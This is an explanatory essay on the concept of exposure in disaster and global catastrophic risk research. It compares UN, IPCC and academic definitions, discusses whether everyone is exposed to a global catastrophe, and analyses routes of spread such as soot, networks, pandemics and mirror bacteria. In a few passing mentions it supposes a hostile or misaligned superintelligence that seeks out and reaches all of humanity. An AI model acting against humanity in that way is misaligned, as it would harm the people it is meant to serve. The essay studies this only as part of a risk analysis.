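# Exposure in global catastrophic risk: is everyone exposed, and what difference does it make?

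## What does exposure mean in the study of disasters?

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a phenomenon or agent that can cause harm, such as an earthquake, a pathogen or a volcanic eruption. Exposure is the presence of people, or of things they need, where a hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is the tendency of exposed people or systems to suffer harm when the hazard arrives. A severe earthquake under an uninhabited desert is a hazard, but it causes no disaster because no one is exposed. The same shaking under a city may kill very few people if the buildings are well braced, because the residents are exposed but less vulnerable.

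The scheme comes from work on floods, storms and earthquakes, where it is clear who lives in the danger zone. Researchers who study global catastrophes have since borrowed it, and some of them set exposure aside because they consider everyone exposed by definition. Whether they are right depends partly on what "exposure" means. Researchers use the word in two senses. The same people count as exposed under both in most earthquakes, but not in a disaster that spreads through trade or power lines.

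### The five components

The definitions with the broadest official backing come from a United Nations working group of government experts, whose report the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes them as its standard terminology. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own definitions in *Annex I*, the glossary to its Sixth Assessment synthesis report.

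The UN defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. It calls a hazard that occurs at a particular place and time a hazardous event. For example, a fault that could slip is a hazard, and the earthquake when it slips is a hazardous event. The UN definition excludes armed conflict, so it doesn't cover nuclear war. The IPCC's definition refers to the potential occurrence of a natural or human-induced physical event or trend. Researchers who study global catastrophe need a broader definition than either, and they also apply the term to wars and hostile AI systems.

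UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) applies the term to people, housing, infrastructure, production capacities and other "tangible human assets" in hazard-prone areas. The IPCC's definition adds livelihoods, species, ecosystems and cultural assets, and refers to "places and settings that could be adversely affected" rather than hazard-prone areas. A setting need not be a geographic location, so this wording leaves more room for harm that spreads from one place to another.

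UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person, community or system more susceptible to a hazard's impacts. The IPCC defines it as the propensity to be adversely affected, including a lack of capacity to cope and adapt.

The UN defines **capacity** in its own entry as the strengths, attributes and resources that a community has for managing and reducing risk. These include infrastructure, institutions, skills, leadership and social ties. The IPCC glossary instead treats a lack of capacity as something that makes people vulnerable.

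In disaster work, **response** means what people do just before, during or right after a disaster to save lives, protect health and meet basic needs. The IPCC uses the word for what societies do about climate change, such as cutting emissions. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) treat such responses as a source of risk in their own right in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, a guidance document for IPCC authors, because a policy can fail or do damage elsewhere. They say the scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability does not generally apply to that kind of risk, since a climatic event may play no direct part in it.

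Nathaniel Cooke's primer on disaster risk, edited by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, illustrates all five components with an earthquake that strikes a village. The earthquake is the hazard. The village is exposed because it stands in an earthquake zone, and vulnerable because its buildings are poorly constructed and it has no warning system. Its capacity lies in people who have lived through disasters before and own useful tools. The response is the relief operation they eventually organise.

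People can change each component in a different way. A planning law that keeps houses out of the high-risk zone reduces exposure, and steel ties between walls and roofs reduce vulnerability. Training adds capacity, which helps only when people use it in a response. None of these measures makes the fault less likely to slip.

The example also shows that the categories overlap. Cooke lists the missing warning system as a vulnerability, but the UN counts infrastructure and institutions as capacity, so it could equally be called a gap in capacity. Cooke adds that the earthquake might set off a landslide above the village, which would be a second hazard, or destroy the only granary, and famine and social strife might follow. If the granary were destroyed, a family visiting relatives in another valley that night would go hungry even though the shaking never reached them.

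### An inventory or an interface

Disaster analysts usually measure exposure by drawing the area where a hazard may strike and listing the people, buildings and other assets inside it. By that count, the family's house was exposed to the earthquake but the family was not. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a guide from UNDRR's information site, describes where the data come from. Local lists use household surveys, aerial photographs and architectural drawings, national lists use censuses and business listings, and global lists use satellite data. Complete national inventories of public infrastructure are rare in most developing countries, and coarse data can hide local differences. The lists also go out of date as people move and cities grow, but analysts can check them.

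Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who write on law and policy, use the word differently. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first presented in 2016), they call exposure the "reaction surface", meaning the number, scope and nature of the points where a hazard and a vulnerability meet. In their shorthand, a hazard is what kills us, a vulnerability is how we die, and exposure is the medium between the two. They are interested in how whole civilisations fail, often slowly and through several systems at once, and nobody can draw a hazard zone for such failures and count the houses in it. They sort exposure into four kinds, according to how it comes about.

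The two meanings of exposure coincide for a simple earthquake. In Liu and colleagues' earthquake example, exposure just means that the buildings stand in an earthquake zone. Cooke defines exposure as an inventory and then explains it with the phrase "reaction surface", apparently without seeing any conflict. The two meanings conflict once people share a system that extends beyond the hazard zone.

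Suppose a flood destroys a large substation, and a town 300 kilometres away, on dry ground, loses electricity for three weeks. Patients in the town's hospital die. An analyst with an inventory lists the substation as an exposed asset and the town as not exposed to the flood. Under the UN terminology, the townspeople are "indirectly affected", and indirect economic losses can occur outside the hazard area, but these terms describe consequences, so the town still has no exposure to the flood. On the interface meaning, the shared grid is itself the town's exposure, because the flood affects the hospital through it.

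The inventory can accommodate this case. The UN counts infrastructure failures among technological hazards and accepts that a natural event may cause them, so the analyst can treat the blackout as a second hazard, draw its area, and find the town inside. This works well enough after the blackout, but doing it beforehand requires someone to have already traced the dependence, which a map of flood plains doesn't show.

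The worst problem with the interface meaning is that almost anything can count as exposure. Liu and colleagues classify shared infrastructures such as the internet and energy markets as exposures rather than vulnerabilities, because they create new interfaces between hazards and weaknesses. But the same paper lists national electricity grids, which are centralised and built alike, as a vulnerability to solar flares. Both descriptions are defensible, since a grid can be fragile and can also carry harm from one place to another. But a classification that puts nearly the same thing in two categories doesn't help anyone count exposures. The paper's examples of exposure also include nuclear power and synthetic biology, which many readers would call hazards.

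It is clearer to keep the word "exposure" and distinguish two kinds. A population has *physical exposure* when the hazard itself reaches it, as the flood reaches the people living beside the substation. It has *exposure through dependence* when the hazard strikes elsewhere and harms the population by cutting off trade, fuel, medicines or other supplies. The distant town has no physical exposure to the flood but considerable exposure through dependence. The same is true of the family in the next valley, whose grain was in the village.

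### Risk as a product

Liu and colleagues write the relation between the parts as a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The equation comes from disaster studies, where its general form is common. An earlier version of the PreventionWeb guide gave it for disaster risk. Because the equation multiplies its parts, the risk is zero if any part is zero, so there is no risk without exposure. If the parts were added instead, a large enough hazard would mean a large risk even where nobody lived.

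PreventionWeb illustrates the role of exposure with two Category 5 typhoons that crossed the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Lekima's winds peaked at around 240 kilometres an hour, and it had no impact on people or assets. Haiyan's winds reached 315 kilometres an hour, and it affected 11 million people, caused more than 6,000 casualties and did more than $1.5 billion of damage. The comparison is imperfect because Haiyan's winds were about 30% faster, but a storm as strong as Lekima could have a toll of zero only because nobody was in its path.

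With well-chosen units, the formula can be ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance each year of producing a severe earthquake, 2,000 people live in the village above it, and such an earthquake would kill 5% of them. Expected deaths are 0.01 × 2,000 × 0.05, or one a year. Building stronger houses that halve the death rate would halve expected deaths, and so would moving half the people away. The benefit of changing one factor depends on the others, so stronger houses save no lives in a village that everyone has left. UNDRR describes this kind of calculation when it says that analysts can combine counts of exposed people with their vulnerability and capacity to estimate risk quantitatively.

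Nobody has comparable units for a civilisation's interface with a hazard. Liu and colleagues note that their formula expresses how several variables relate and is not a mathematically valid equation. Cooke makes the same point about a longer version, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability/capacity × response. He would rather write risk as an unspecified function of the five, *f*(H, E, V, C, R), and he warns readers against plugging in numbers, because the formula is only a concise picture of what risk consists of and its parts overlap. His warning is justified, because the longer version, calculated from left to right, gives a risk of zero for a village that mounts no response. If response is moved into the denominator with capacity, the same village's risk becomes infinite. And because the parts overlap, an analyst who enters a missing warning system as both high vulnerability and low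 capacity counts it twice.

Exposure is still a necessary condition for harm, since a hazard that reaches nobody by any route harms nobody. But an inventory of the flood plain gives the distant town zero exposure, and the formula therefore gives it zero risk, even though the hospital's patients die. Zero exposure implies zero risk only if exposure includes dependence.

The corresponding claim about hazards, that there is no risk without one, is less secure. Liu and colleagues argue that minor events can bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but that some outside trigger is always necessary. Cooke allows that tightly interconnected systems can change suddenly, and sometimes catastrophically, through their internal behaviour alone. If he is right, there can be risk without a hazard, unless we stretch "hazard" to include the system's own workings.

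The importance of exposure relative to vulnerability seems to depend on the size of the hazard. Cooke writes that the outcome of an event usually depends more on vulnerabilities than on hazards, but PreventionWeb reports growing evidence that exposure matters more than vulnerability when hazards are extreme. Its example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which put everyone in its path at risk whatever their income or social class, and in which only timely evacuation could have saved lives. PreventionWeb does not claim that everyone fared alike. Liu and colleagues think that for a few hazards of enormous magnitude, such as a physics experiment that wrecked the Earth's astronomical neighbourhood, both exposure and vulnerability become marginal and only the hazard is worth managing.

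### Global catastrophic and existential risk

The term "existential risk" describes how bad a disaster would be. Liu and colleagues adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction meets this definition, and so would a permanent stagnation in which billions of people went on living. A disaster that killed most people would not meet it if humanity could eventually recover its prospects.

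A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm on a world scale, but authors disagree about the threshold. Liu and colleagues quote a definition that gives no number, only "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in the introduction to their 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, left the boundary vague but thought that 10,000 deaths would fall short of it and 10 million would be enough. Other authors require the death of a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. A pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, would meet only the lower of these two thresholds.

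The great majority of people may survive a catastrophe that meets either threshold. The death toll alone does not show whether the hazard reached the survivors.

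## Is everyone exposed to a global catastrophe by definition?

Cooke reports that people who study global catastrophic risk sometimes dismiss exposure because "everyone is exposed by definition". If they are right, there is no point in finding out who lies within a hazard's reach. Cooke replies that the claim isn't always true, and that thinking about exposure brings out the benefits of insulating people from particular kinds of hazard, for instance on island refuges. Cooke also argues that exposure matters even where the claim is true. If a malevolent superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans, could reach everybody, it still could reach nobody before someone built it. Cooke wants to know what steps took humanity from "wholly unexposed to wholly exposed" and where someone could have intervened.

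Cooke doesn't name anyone who makes the claim, and authors who defend it in print are hard to find. The closest statement is in Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which describes such a risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperilled". That line concerns how much is at stake and doesn't say that every person is within a hazard's reach. Sundaram and Mani (2025) quote it among several competing definitions in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review commissioned by UNDRR and the International Science Council.

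More often, researchers leave exposure out without giving a reason. According to Sundaram and Mani, Liu and colleagues use the formula risk = hazard × vulnerability, although the original formula includes exposure as a third factor. Sundaram and Mani also describe a 2025 framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues that explains global catastrophic risk through hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk (risk that becomes active only in certain future conditions, such as the aftermath of a first catastrophe). It does not list exposure separately either, though amplification may partly overlap with it.

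### What follows from the definitions

The usual definitions of a global catastrophe don't support the claim. Sundaram and Mani adopt the threshold of 10% of the world's population, and mention a stricter one from Kemp and colleagues (2022), who require the loss of at least 25% together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The share of humanity that dies in a catastrophe, *d*, is the share that the catastrophe reaches, *r*, multiplied by the death rate among the people it reaches, *m*:

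*d* = *r* × *m*

A hazard can meet the 10% threshold without reaching everyone, so *r* can be less than 1. If it kills everyone it reaches, it has to reach only a tenth of humanity, and if it kills a fifth of them, it has to reach half.

Sundaram and Mani name the Black Death as one of the few events in human history that may have passed the 10% threshold. It spread through Eurasia and North Africa in the fourteenth century but did not reach the peoples of the Americas, who had no trade with those continents. Their isolation ended once European ships began to cross the Atlantic regularly. The ocean had prevented their exposure to the diseases colonists carried without making them less vulnerable. ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) review of extinction risks, *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that these diseases killed 90% of the indigenous population.

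Extinction seems a better case for the claim, because it requires both *r* and *m* to be 1. If everybody died, something must have reached them all by the end, but some groups may have been out of reach when the hazard began. A remote village might be safe from an outbreak in March and catch the disease in November from the crew of a supply ship.

It also does not show that a single hazard reached everyone. Sundaram and Mani reproduce an extinction scenario by Tonn and Stiefel (2013) that starts with the destruction of the world's oil resources. Global institutions collapse, pandemics and starvation kill much of the population, and the survivors live in separate enclaves. The last few people cannot adapt, are vulnerable to natural disasters, and die. The people in the final enclave have survived the loss of oil and the pandemics, but may die in a flood, for example.

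ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that a catastrophe on this scale would have to eliminate virtually all humans, across the wide range of environments they inhabit, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The hazard might therefore never reach some people. For example, the last humans could be a dozen elderly people at a remote research station who die of old age.

A defender of the claim could reply that an existential hazard is, by definition, one that can reach everyone. This makes the claim true, but then nobody can call a pathogen or a war an existential hazard without first showing that it has that reach. ÓhÉigeartaigh applies this standard to natural pandemics. To cause extinction, he says, a disease would have to spread to nearly all humans and also be extremely lethal or cause infertility at extremely high rates, and he knows of no credible work that presents a plausible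 path to extinction from a natural pandemic alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for the same kind of argument about AI. Because populations are dispersed and live in different circumstances, someone who predicts extinction has to explain both how extreme harm would begin and why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

The claim is true by definition on one reading, where the thing at risk is humanity's long-term potential, which belongs to the species and has no location. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction while perhaps still living in material comfort. An islander whose daily life never changed would have lost as much of that influence as anyone else. Bostrom's phrase about humankind as a whole suits this collective reading. But analysts who study exposure need to know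 which people a pathogen or a cloud of soot could reach, and this reading doesn't help with that. Cooke complains that forecasters tend to imagine hazards striking an abstract, undifferentiated "humanity", and that picture makes it easy to assume, mistakenly, that what is true of the species is true of each of its members.

### Before the event and after it

Exposure is a fact about what a hazard could reach, so a population can be exposed for centuries without anything happening to it. Whether a hazard reached the population is a fact about one event. Asteroids show why it helps to keep the two apart. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) gives the expected loss from an impact as

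*R* = *P* × *ψ* × *V*(*S*)

where *P* is the probability of the impact, *ψ* is the exposed population, and *V*(*S*) is the share of those people whom the impact would kill, which depends on the severity *S* of its effects. The exposed population comes from a map of where people lived in 2015, so *ψ* can be large for an impact near a big city and very small for one in a remote desert.

An asteroid that astronomers have not yet found could hit anyone, and in that sense everyone on Earth is exposed. Once astronomers know its trajectory, they can rule out harm to most people if the asteroid is too small to disturb the climate. "Anyone could be hit" is therefore a different claim from "everyone could be hit at once". Many hazards could hit anyone but could never kill more than a small part of humanity. To cause extinction in a single event, a hazard must be able to hit everyone at once.

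People can survive a catastrophe even if they are exposed to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the impact of an asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that formed the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago, could threaten human extinction, though some scholars believe that some populations would survive. Those survivors would probably live under the same darkened sky as everyone else, so they would be exposed to it but less vulnerable.

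### Four questions about one population

A useful test of exposure has to work before the event, and for one population at a time. The test below is a proposal made here, not an established method. For a given hazard and a given population, it asks:

1. Is there a route by which harm could arrive?
2. Can the route carry enough harm to matter?
3. How soon could the harm arrive?
4. Does the route carry the hazard itself, or does the harm come through dependence on something the hazard has damaged elsewhere?

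Suppose 40,000 people live on an island 2,000 kilometres from the nearest port. They grow all their own food, but their tractors, fishing boats and generators run on diesel. A tanker brings the diesel every three months, and the island's tanks hold enough for six months.

A new pathogen that spreads between people can reach the island only if someone lands there. One infected sailor is enough, because the pathogen multiplies after it arrives. When it arrives depends on when the next ship docks and how early the islanders hear of the outbreak. If the disease makes people ill within days, the islanders may have time to turn ships away. While they do so, they have no physical exposure, provided that birds and other animals don't carry the infection. Gopal and colleagues (2023), whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises, describe a "stealth" scenario in which an agent with a long incubation period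 infects people without symptoms at first and spreads to most of humanity. The islanders would have much less chance of keeping out such an agent, because it could be on the island before anyone thought of closing the harbour.

Smoke from burning cities can travel through the upper atmosphere and darken the sky over the island, and the islanders can't close that route. The second question is the uncertain one for them. They might lose part of a harvest if the dimming is slight and all of it if the dimming is severe, and research teams disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. The harm would begin with the first failed harvest, and people would go hungry when their stores ran out. This is physical exposure, because the loss of sunlight itself reaches the island.

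The islanders can lose their fuel imports even if no pathogen or soot reaches the island. If the refinery's workers are dead or the port has burned, the tanker won't come, and the islanders will have three to six months of diesel, depending on when the last one arrived. They are exposed because they depend on imported fuel. Losing it may be less deadly than the pathogen or the soot if they can go back to draught animals and sails, but it may be far worse if the pumps that supply their drinking water also run on diesel.

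The three cases also interact. Closing the harbour keeps out the pathogen, but it also keeps out the tanker unless the crew can unload without meeting anyone. The islanders can therefore end their physical exposure to the disease, but the same decision limits how long they can go before their exposure through dependence harms them. An analyst who recorded the island simply as "exposed" or "unexposed" to a pandemic would miss this.

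The second question is the weakest part of the test, because how much harm is enough depends partly on how vulnerable the islanders are. Exposure and vulnerability overlap less if the analyst measures changes in what reaches the island, such as sunlight or diesel, and estimates deaths separately. The test also can't reveal a route that nobody has thought of, so a finding that a population is unexposed is only as reliable as the search for routes.

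### How people come to be exposed

Cooke's second answer concerns the origin of exposure, and Liu and colleagues classify exposure on that basis. Their four kinds are as follows.

| Kind | How the exposure arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | People exist, as humans on Earth | Events in outer space, supervolcanoes, hostile alien life |
| Indirect | Social arrangements with another purpose cause it indirectly | AI, nuclear power, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, scientific curiosity, extreme climate change, unsustainable fishing |
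| Direct | Social structures with another purpose cause it directly | Political inertia, war, messages sent to possible aliens, local ecosystem collapse, deforestation |
| Intentional | Society imposes it on purpose | Nuclear and biological weapons kept for deterrence |

In this scheme, "direct" and "indirect" describe how society causes the exposure, not whether the hazard itself reaches people or harms them through their dependence on trade. States that keep nuclear weapons for deterrence create intentional exposure, and the island would be exposed both physically and through dependence, because a war with those weapons could dim its sunlight and stop its tanker.

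The boundaries between kinds of exposure are not always clear. Liu and colleagues classify deforestation as direct exposure and extreme climate change as indirect exposure, although deforestation contributes to climate change. Their discussion of intentional exposure also covers people who knowingly stay in dangerous places. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Residents of Tehran, Kathmandu and San Francisco stay in known disaster zones for reasons of culture, history, identity or economy, which Liu and colleagues call legitimate. Intentional exposure therefore includes both accepting a danger to one's own home and threatening another country with nuclear weapons, which have different motives and call for different policies.

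Only ontological exposure comes close to exposure by definition, and even that can change. Liu and colleagues group its examples together because escaping them would take measures beyond present technology, and they admit that this threshold can move. ÓhÉigeartaigh's extreme example is the brightening Sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. By then, humans may have adapted or spread beyond the planet.

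The other three kinds of exposure began when people built or did something, which supports Cooke's second answer. Liu and colleagues write one version of their formula in which the hazard and the vulnerability are ordinary and only the exposure is "existential". They give no example, but a world that ran on one shared infrastructure would fit, since a modest shock to it could do harm everywhere. Universal exposure would then result from decisions about how to connect things, and later decisions could reduce it.

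### Vacuum decay

Everyone is unavoidably exposed to a few hazards, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and alter the physics on which chemistry depends. Liu and colleagues list vacuum decay in their table of vulnerabilities because human biochemistry works only under a narrow range of physical laws. They count it, along with a physics accident, among the few hazards so large that exposure hardly matters.

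The answers to the four questions here are that the harm travels through space itself, is total, arrives without warning, and is physical. No island or bunker would protect anyone from it.

The arithmetic also becomes simpler. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which dates from a time when the world had about 6 billion people, considers experiments that might destroy the Earth and gives the expected number of deaths as

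*E* = *p* × *N*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *N* is the world's population. If the expected number of deaths is to be far below one, *p* has to be far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in six billion. This is the asteroid calculation with the whole of humanity as the exposed population and a death rate of 100%. Exposure is still in the calculation, and it is the reason why so tiny a probability matters. But it is the same number every time, so nobody learns anything by mapping it, and nobody can lower the risk by moving people or building refuges.

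Cooke's second answer still applies to an experiment, because nobody is exposed to the accident until someone decides to run the experiment. It doesn't apply to a vacuum that decays on its own, because there was no earlier period of safety for a decision to end.

### Is exposure only an edge case?

One reader of Cooke's primer objected that even if exposure matters for existential risk in some edge cases, it may not be prominent enough to belong in a framework for the subject. The reader also thought the primer contained many examples of people who want to fit every risk into a framework they already have.

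The objection gets some support from research on floods, where it is fairly easy to establish who is exposed. *A Review on Flood Risk Conceptual Frameworks and Development of Hierarchical Structures* (2024) finds no agreement on whether exposure should be a separate component of risk. Crichton's widely used "risk triangle" has hazard, exposure and vulnerability as separate sides. The MOVE framework, from a European project on vulnerability, counts exposure as one of the causes of vulnerability, alongside susceptibility and lack of resilience. The review considers it clearer to include exposure in vulnerability. If flood researchers can do without a separate term for exposure, researchers who study extinction need not have one either.

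Another reader remarked that exposure and vulnerability must vary widely between people. The primer's author agreed, adding that vulnerability is usually greater among people in poverty and marginalised minorities. He called humanity's actual exposures and vulnerabilities a major and shocking research gap, because most work on disaster risk reduction aims at those two factors and not at hazards. This is a good reason to study who suffers most in a catastrophe, but it doesn't answer the edge-case objection, because a hazard could kill the poor first and still kill everyone eventually.

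Even rare exceptions to universal exposure matter, because extinction requires everyone to die. If a pathogen reaches 99.99% of humanity, more than 800,000 people are still out of its reach, and whether the species survives depends largely on them. An analyst who rounds exposure up to 100% leaves them out. It doesn't matter much whether the framework lists them under exposure or vulnerability, as long as someone asks who they are and what could still reach them.

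This reply works only for hazards that might leave some people unexposed, so the strength of the objection depends on how much of the total risk comes from hazards that would expose everyone. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Unaligned AI accounts for about one in ten (roughly 60% of the total) and engineered pandemics for about one in thirty (20%). Sundaram and Mani report these estimates along with criticism that they are subjective. A pandemic might well miss some people. But if nobody could escape a hostile superintelligence, then on Ord's numbers everyone would be exposed to the source of more than half of existential risk, and the reader who called the exceptions edge cases would be largely right.

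## By what routes can a hazard reach the whole population?

Whether exceptions to universal exposure are rare depends on how hazards spread. Distance protects people better from soot than from a virus, because soot thins out as it travels and a virus doesn't. One useful classification lists the mechanisms that carry a failure around the world, and another follows a catastrophe from its first damage to the death of the last survivors.

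### Critical systems and global spread

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), describe a catastrophe by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. In their example, an asteroid strikes because nobody has the technology to deflect it. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, which undermines the food supply.

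Avin and colleagues define a critical system as one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They sort these systems into seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Human survival depends directly on the lower levels, such as working cells and organs. Food and health systems, at the higher levels, help keep the population at its present size. Failures of prevention range from one person's poor judgement of risk to weak monitoring and enforcement between states.

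A regional crop failure damages a critical system, but it is far from a global catastrophe unless something spreads it. Avin and colleagues sort the mechanisms of spread into three groups.

Natural mechanisms don't depend on human activity. Some astronomical objects and events are big enough to affect the whole planet directly, and wind and water can carry dust or toxins far from their source.

Hazards can spread through the human networks that move people, goods, data and ideas. Infected passengers carry a disease through airports. A cyberattack can spread between connected systems at the speed of digital communication, shutting down health services and disrupting mines and power plants. Ideas spread harm less directly. If instructions for home biology reach thousands of amateurs, one of them may release a pathogen, by accident or on purpose.

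Replicators make copies of themselves. They include bacteria, computer worms, and ideologies that encourage believers to recruit others. Replicators often depend on another mechanism for transport. A modern pandemic needs both a pathogen and a transit network, and a virus that infects several species of fish could travel on ocean currents.

The classification is less useful for finding the people a hazard would miss. It covers how a threat might reach most of humanity, and a virus can spread through airports to most people without reaching a village that has no visitors. It also has no group for attackers who search for their victims, although weaponised AI is one of its eight example scenarios.

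Hazards with different origins can reach people by the same route. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all dim the sunlight and cause mass starvation, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them. Similarly, better veterinary surveillance might prevent one pandemic and better laboratory safety another, but either disease would expose the same people once it spread through air travel.

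Avin and colleagues also classify six strategies for reducing risk. Asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament and restrictions on risky technology mainly prevent hazards. Food production without photosynthesis and tougher digital systems mainly reduce vulnerability. Only the sixth, limiting human contact during a pandemic, works mainly by keeping people away from a hazard that is already spreading.

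### From the first damage to the last survivor

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), ask how a catastrophe starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. Humanity has a layer of defence at each stage, which they call prevention, response and resilience. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is then

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

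where *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe of this kind ends in extinction. If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 1%, then *p* is 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

Halving any factor halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor could be halved the most times with the available money. A factor close to 100% is usually a poor target. For instance, once a large asteroid has hit, there may be little anyone can do to stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

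Exposure mainly governs *e*, because a hazard has to reach everyone in order to kill everyone directly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways in which it could:

- A *ubiquity risk* is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be. Their examples are a deadly gamma-ray burst (a flash of radiation from space) that strikes the entire planet, and a toxin that fills the atmosphere.
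- A *vector risk* reaches people because they carry it with them, as they carry an infection. It would still have to get to submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a disaster shelter.
- An *agency risk* comes from someone, human or not, who deliberately tries to reach everybody.

Extinction can also come indirectly. A *habitat risk* leaves the environment unable to support people, and a *capability risk* destroys some ability that society needs, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years before the last people die. Nuclear war could be either. It might cause a nuclear winter in which nobody can grow food, or it might leave survivors who never rebuild and later die in a disaster that an advanced society could have avoided.

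The factor *e* therefore mixes two questions, whether the hazard reaches everyone and whether humanity then dies out. The following formula, an addition made here, separates them:

*e* = *u* × *k* + (1 − *u*) × *j*

Suppose the probability that the global catastrophe reaches everyone, *u*, is 10%. Suppose also that the probability of extinction is 50% if it does reach everyone (*k*) and 2% if it misses some people (*j*). Then the overall probability of extinction, *e*, is 6.8%. If a well-isolated community halves *u* to 5%, *e* falls to 4.4%, a reduction of about a third. The reduction is less than half because the people the hazard misses may be too few to recover, or may depend on supplies that no longer come.

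Exposure also affects *g*, since many catastrophes become global by reaching more people. How much time people have to avoid exposure depends on how the damage grows. Some risks are global before anyone can respond. Others grow in a few very large steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. An epidemic grows in many smaller steps, which gives people more chances to isolate themselves, unless it spreads very fast or has a long incubation period that hides it. Exposure has less to do with *c*, which concerns whether the harm starts at all.

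### Four routes compared

Together, the two classifications suggest four routes: physical effects that cover the globe, trade and infrastructure networks, things that copy themselves, and agents that seek people out. The protection isolation can offer differs for each route.

Because dust and soot don't multiply, only a limited amount spreads over the planet, usually unevenly. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites climate models in which the effects of a nuclear winter vary greatly between regions.

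The failure of a network harms only the people who depend on it, and it can even block a route by which another hazard would reach them. If ships stop coming to an island, the island loses its diesel supply, but infected sailors also stop arriving.

Partial isolation is much less effective against replicators, because one arrival may be enough to start an outbreak. Suppose 1,000 people would normally visit an island during an epidemic elsewhere, and each independently has a 1% chance of bringing the infection. The infection is then almost certain to reach the island. If the islanders turn away 90% of visitors, the chance is still 63%. They have to turn away 99% to bring it below 10%. By contrast, a 90% cut in the soot reaching an island would probably save most of its harvest.

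Agents differ from the other three because they can look for people who are hiding and adapt to their plans.

Experts who screen hazards seem to give weight to the same features. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, describes a 2023 UNDRR report whose researchers surveyed experts on 302 hazards and selected ten that could escalate into global or existential catastrophe. These ten share features including self-propagation, global geographical scope and the ability to bypass established responses.

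The table below shows which of the four routes apply to each main hazard, with rough speeds. The last column is a judgement about how far each hazard could reach, based on how it spreads. It does not list possible survivors.

| Hazard | Main route | Speed | Who might be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray burst that strikes the whole planet; vacuum decay | Physical | No useful warning | Nobody on Earth |
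| Asteroid about 10 km across | Physical: dust blocks sunlight | Dust within weeks or months; hunger as stores run out | Probably nobody, though some regions may darken less |
| Volcanic super-eruption | Physical: ash over a continent, cooling worldwide | Days for ash, years for cooling | People beyond the ash, though few would escape the cooling |
| Climate change | Physical, then networks through famine, conflict and displacement | Decades | Nobody entirely, though effects vary by region |
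| Sudden halt to solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Physical: rapid warming | Years | Nobody entirely, though effects vary by region |
| Nuclear war | Physical near targets and through soot; networks elsewhere | Hours for weapons, months or years for soot and shortages | People far from targets, perhaps including some Southern Hemisphere islanders |
| Moderate eruption near an infrastructure bottleneck | Networks | Hours to weeks | People who don't rely on the blocked routes or cables |
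| Cyberattack on critical systems | Networks, sometimes with a digital replicator | Seconds to days | People who don't rely on digital systems |
| Natural or engineered pandemic | Replicator that travellers carry | Weeks to months | Isolated communities, submarine crews, people in shelters |
| Mirror bacteria | Replicator that could spread through the environment | Unknown | Perhaps only people in sealed shelters |
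| Misaligned superintelligence | Agent | Unknown | Disputed |

### Would mirror bacteria defeat isolation?

An island can in principle keep out most human diseases, because they need a human carrier. Mirror bacteria would not need one. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. None exists, and Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, judged that making one was probably at least a decade away and warned that nobody should try.

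The concern is that the immune systems of humans, and of many animals and plants, might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium, because many biological defences work by recognising or digesting molecules of a particular shape. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not multiply in it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not control it either. If it could also find enough food in soil or water, it could persist without a human host.

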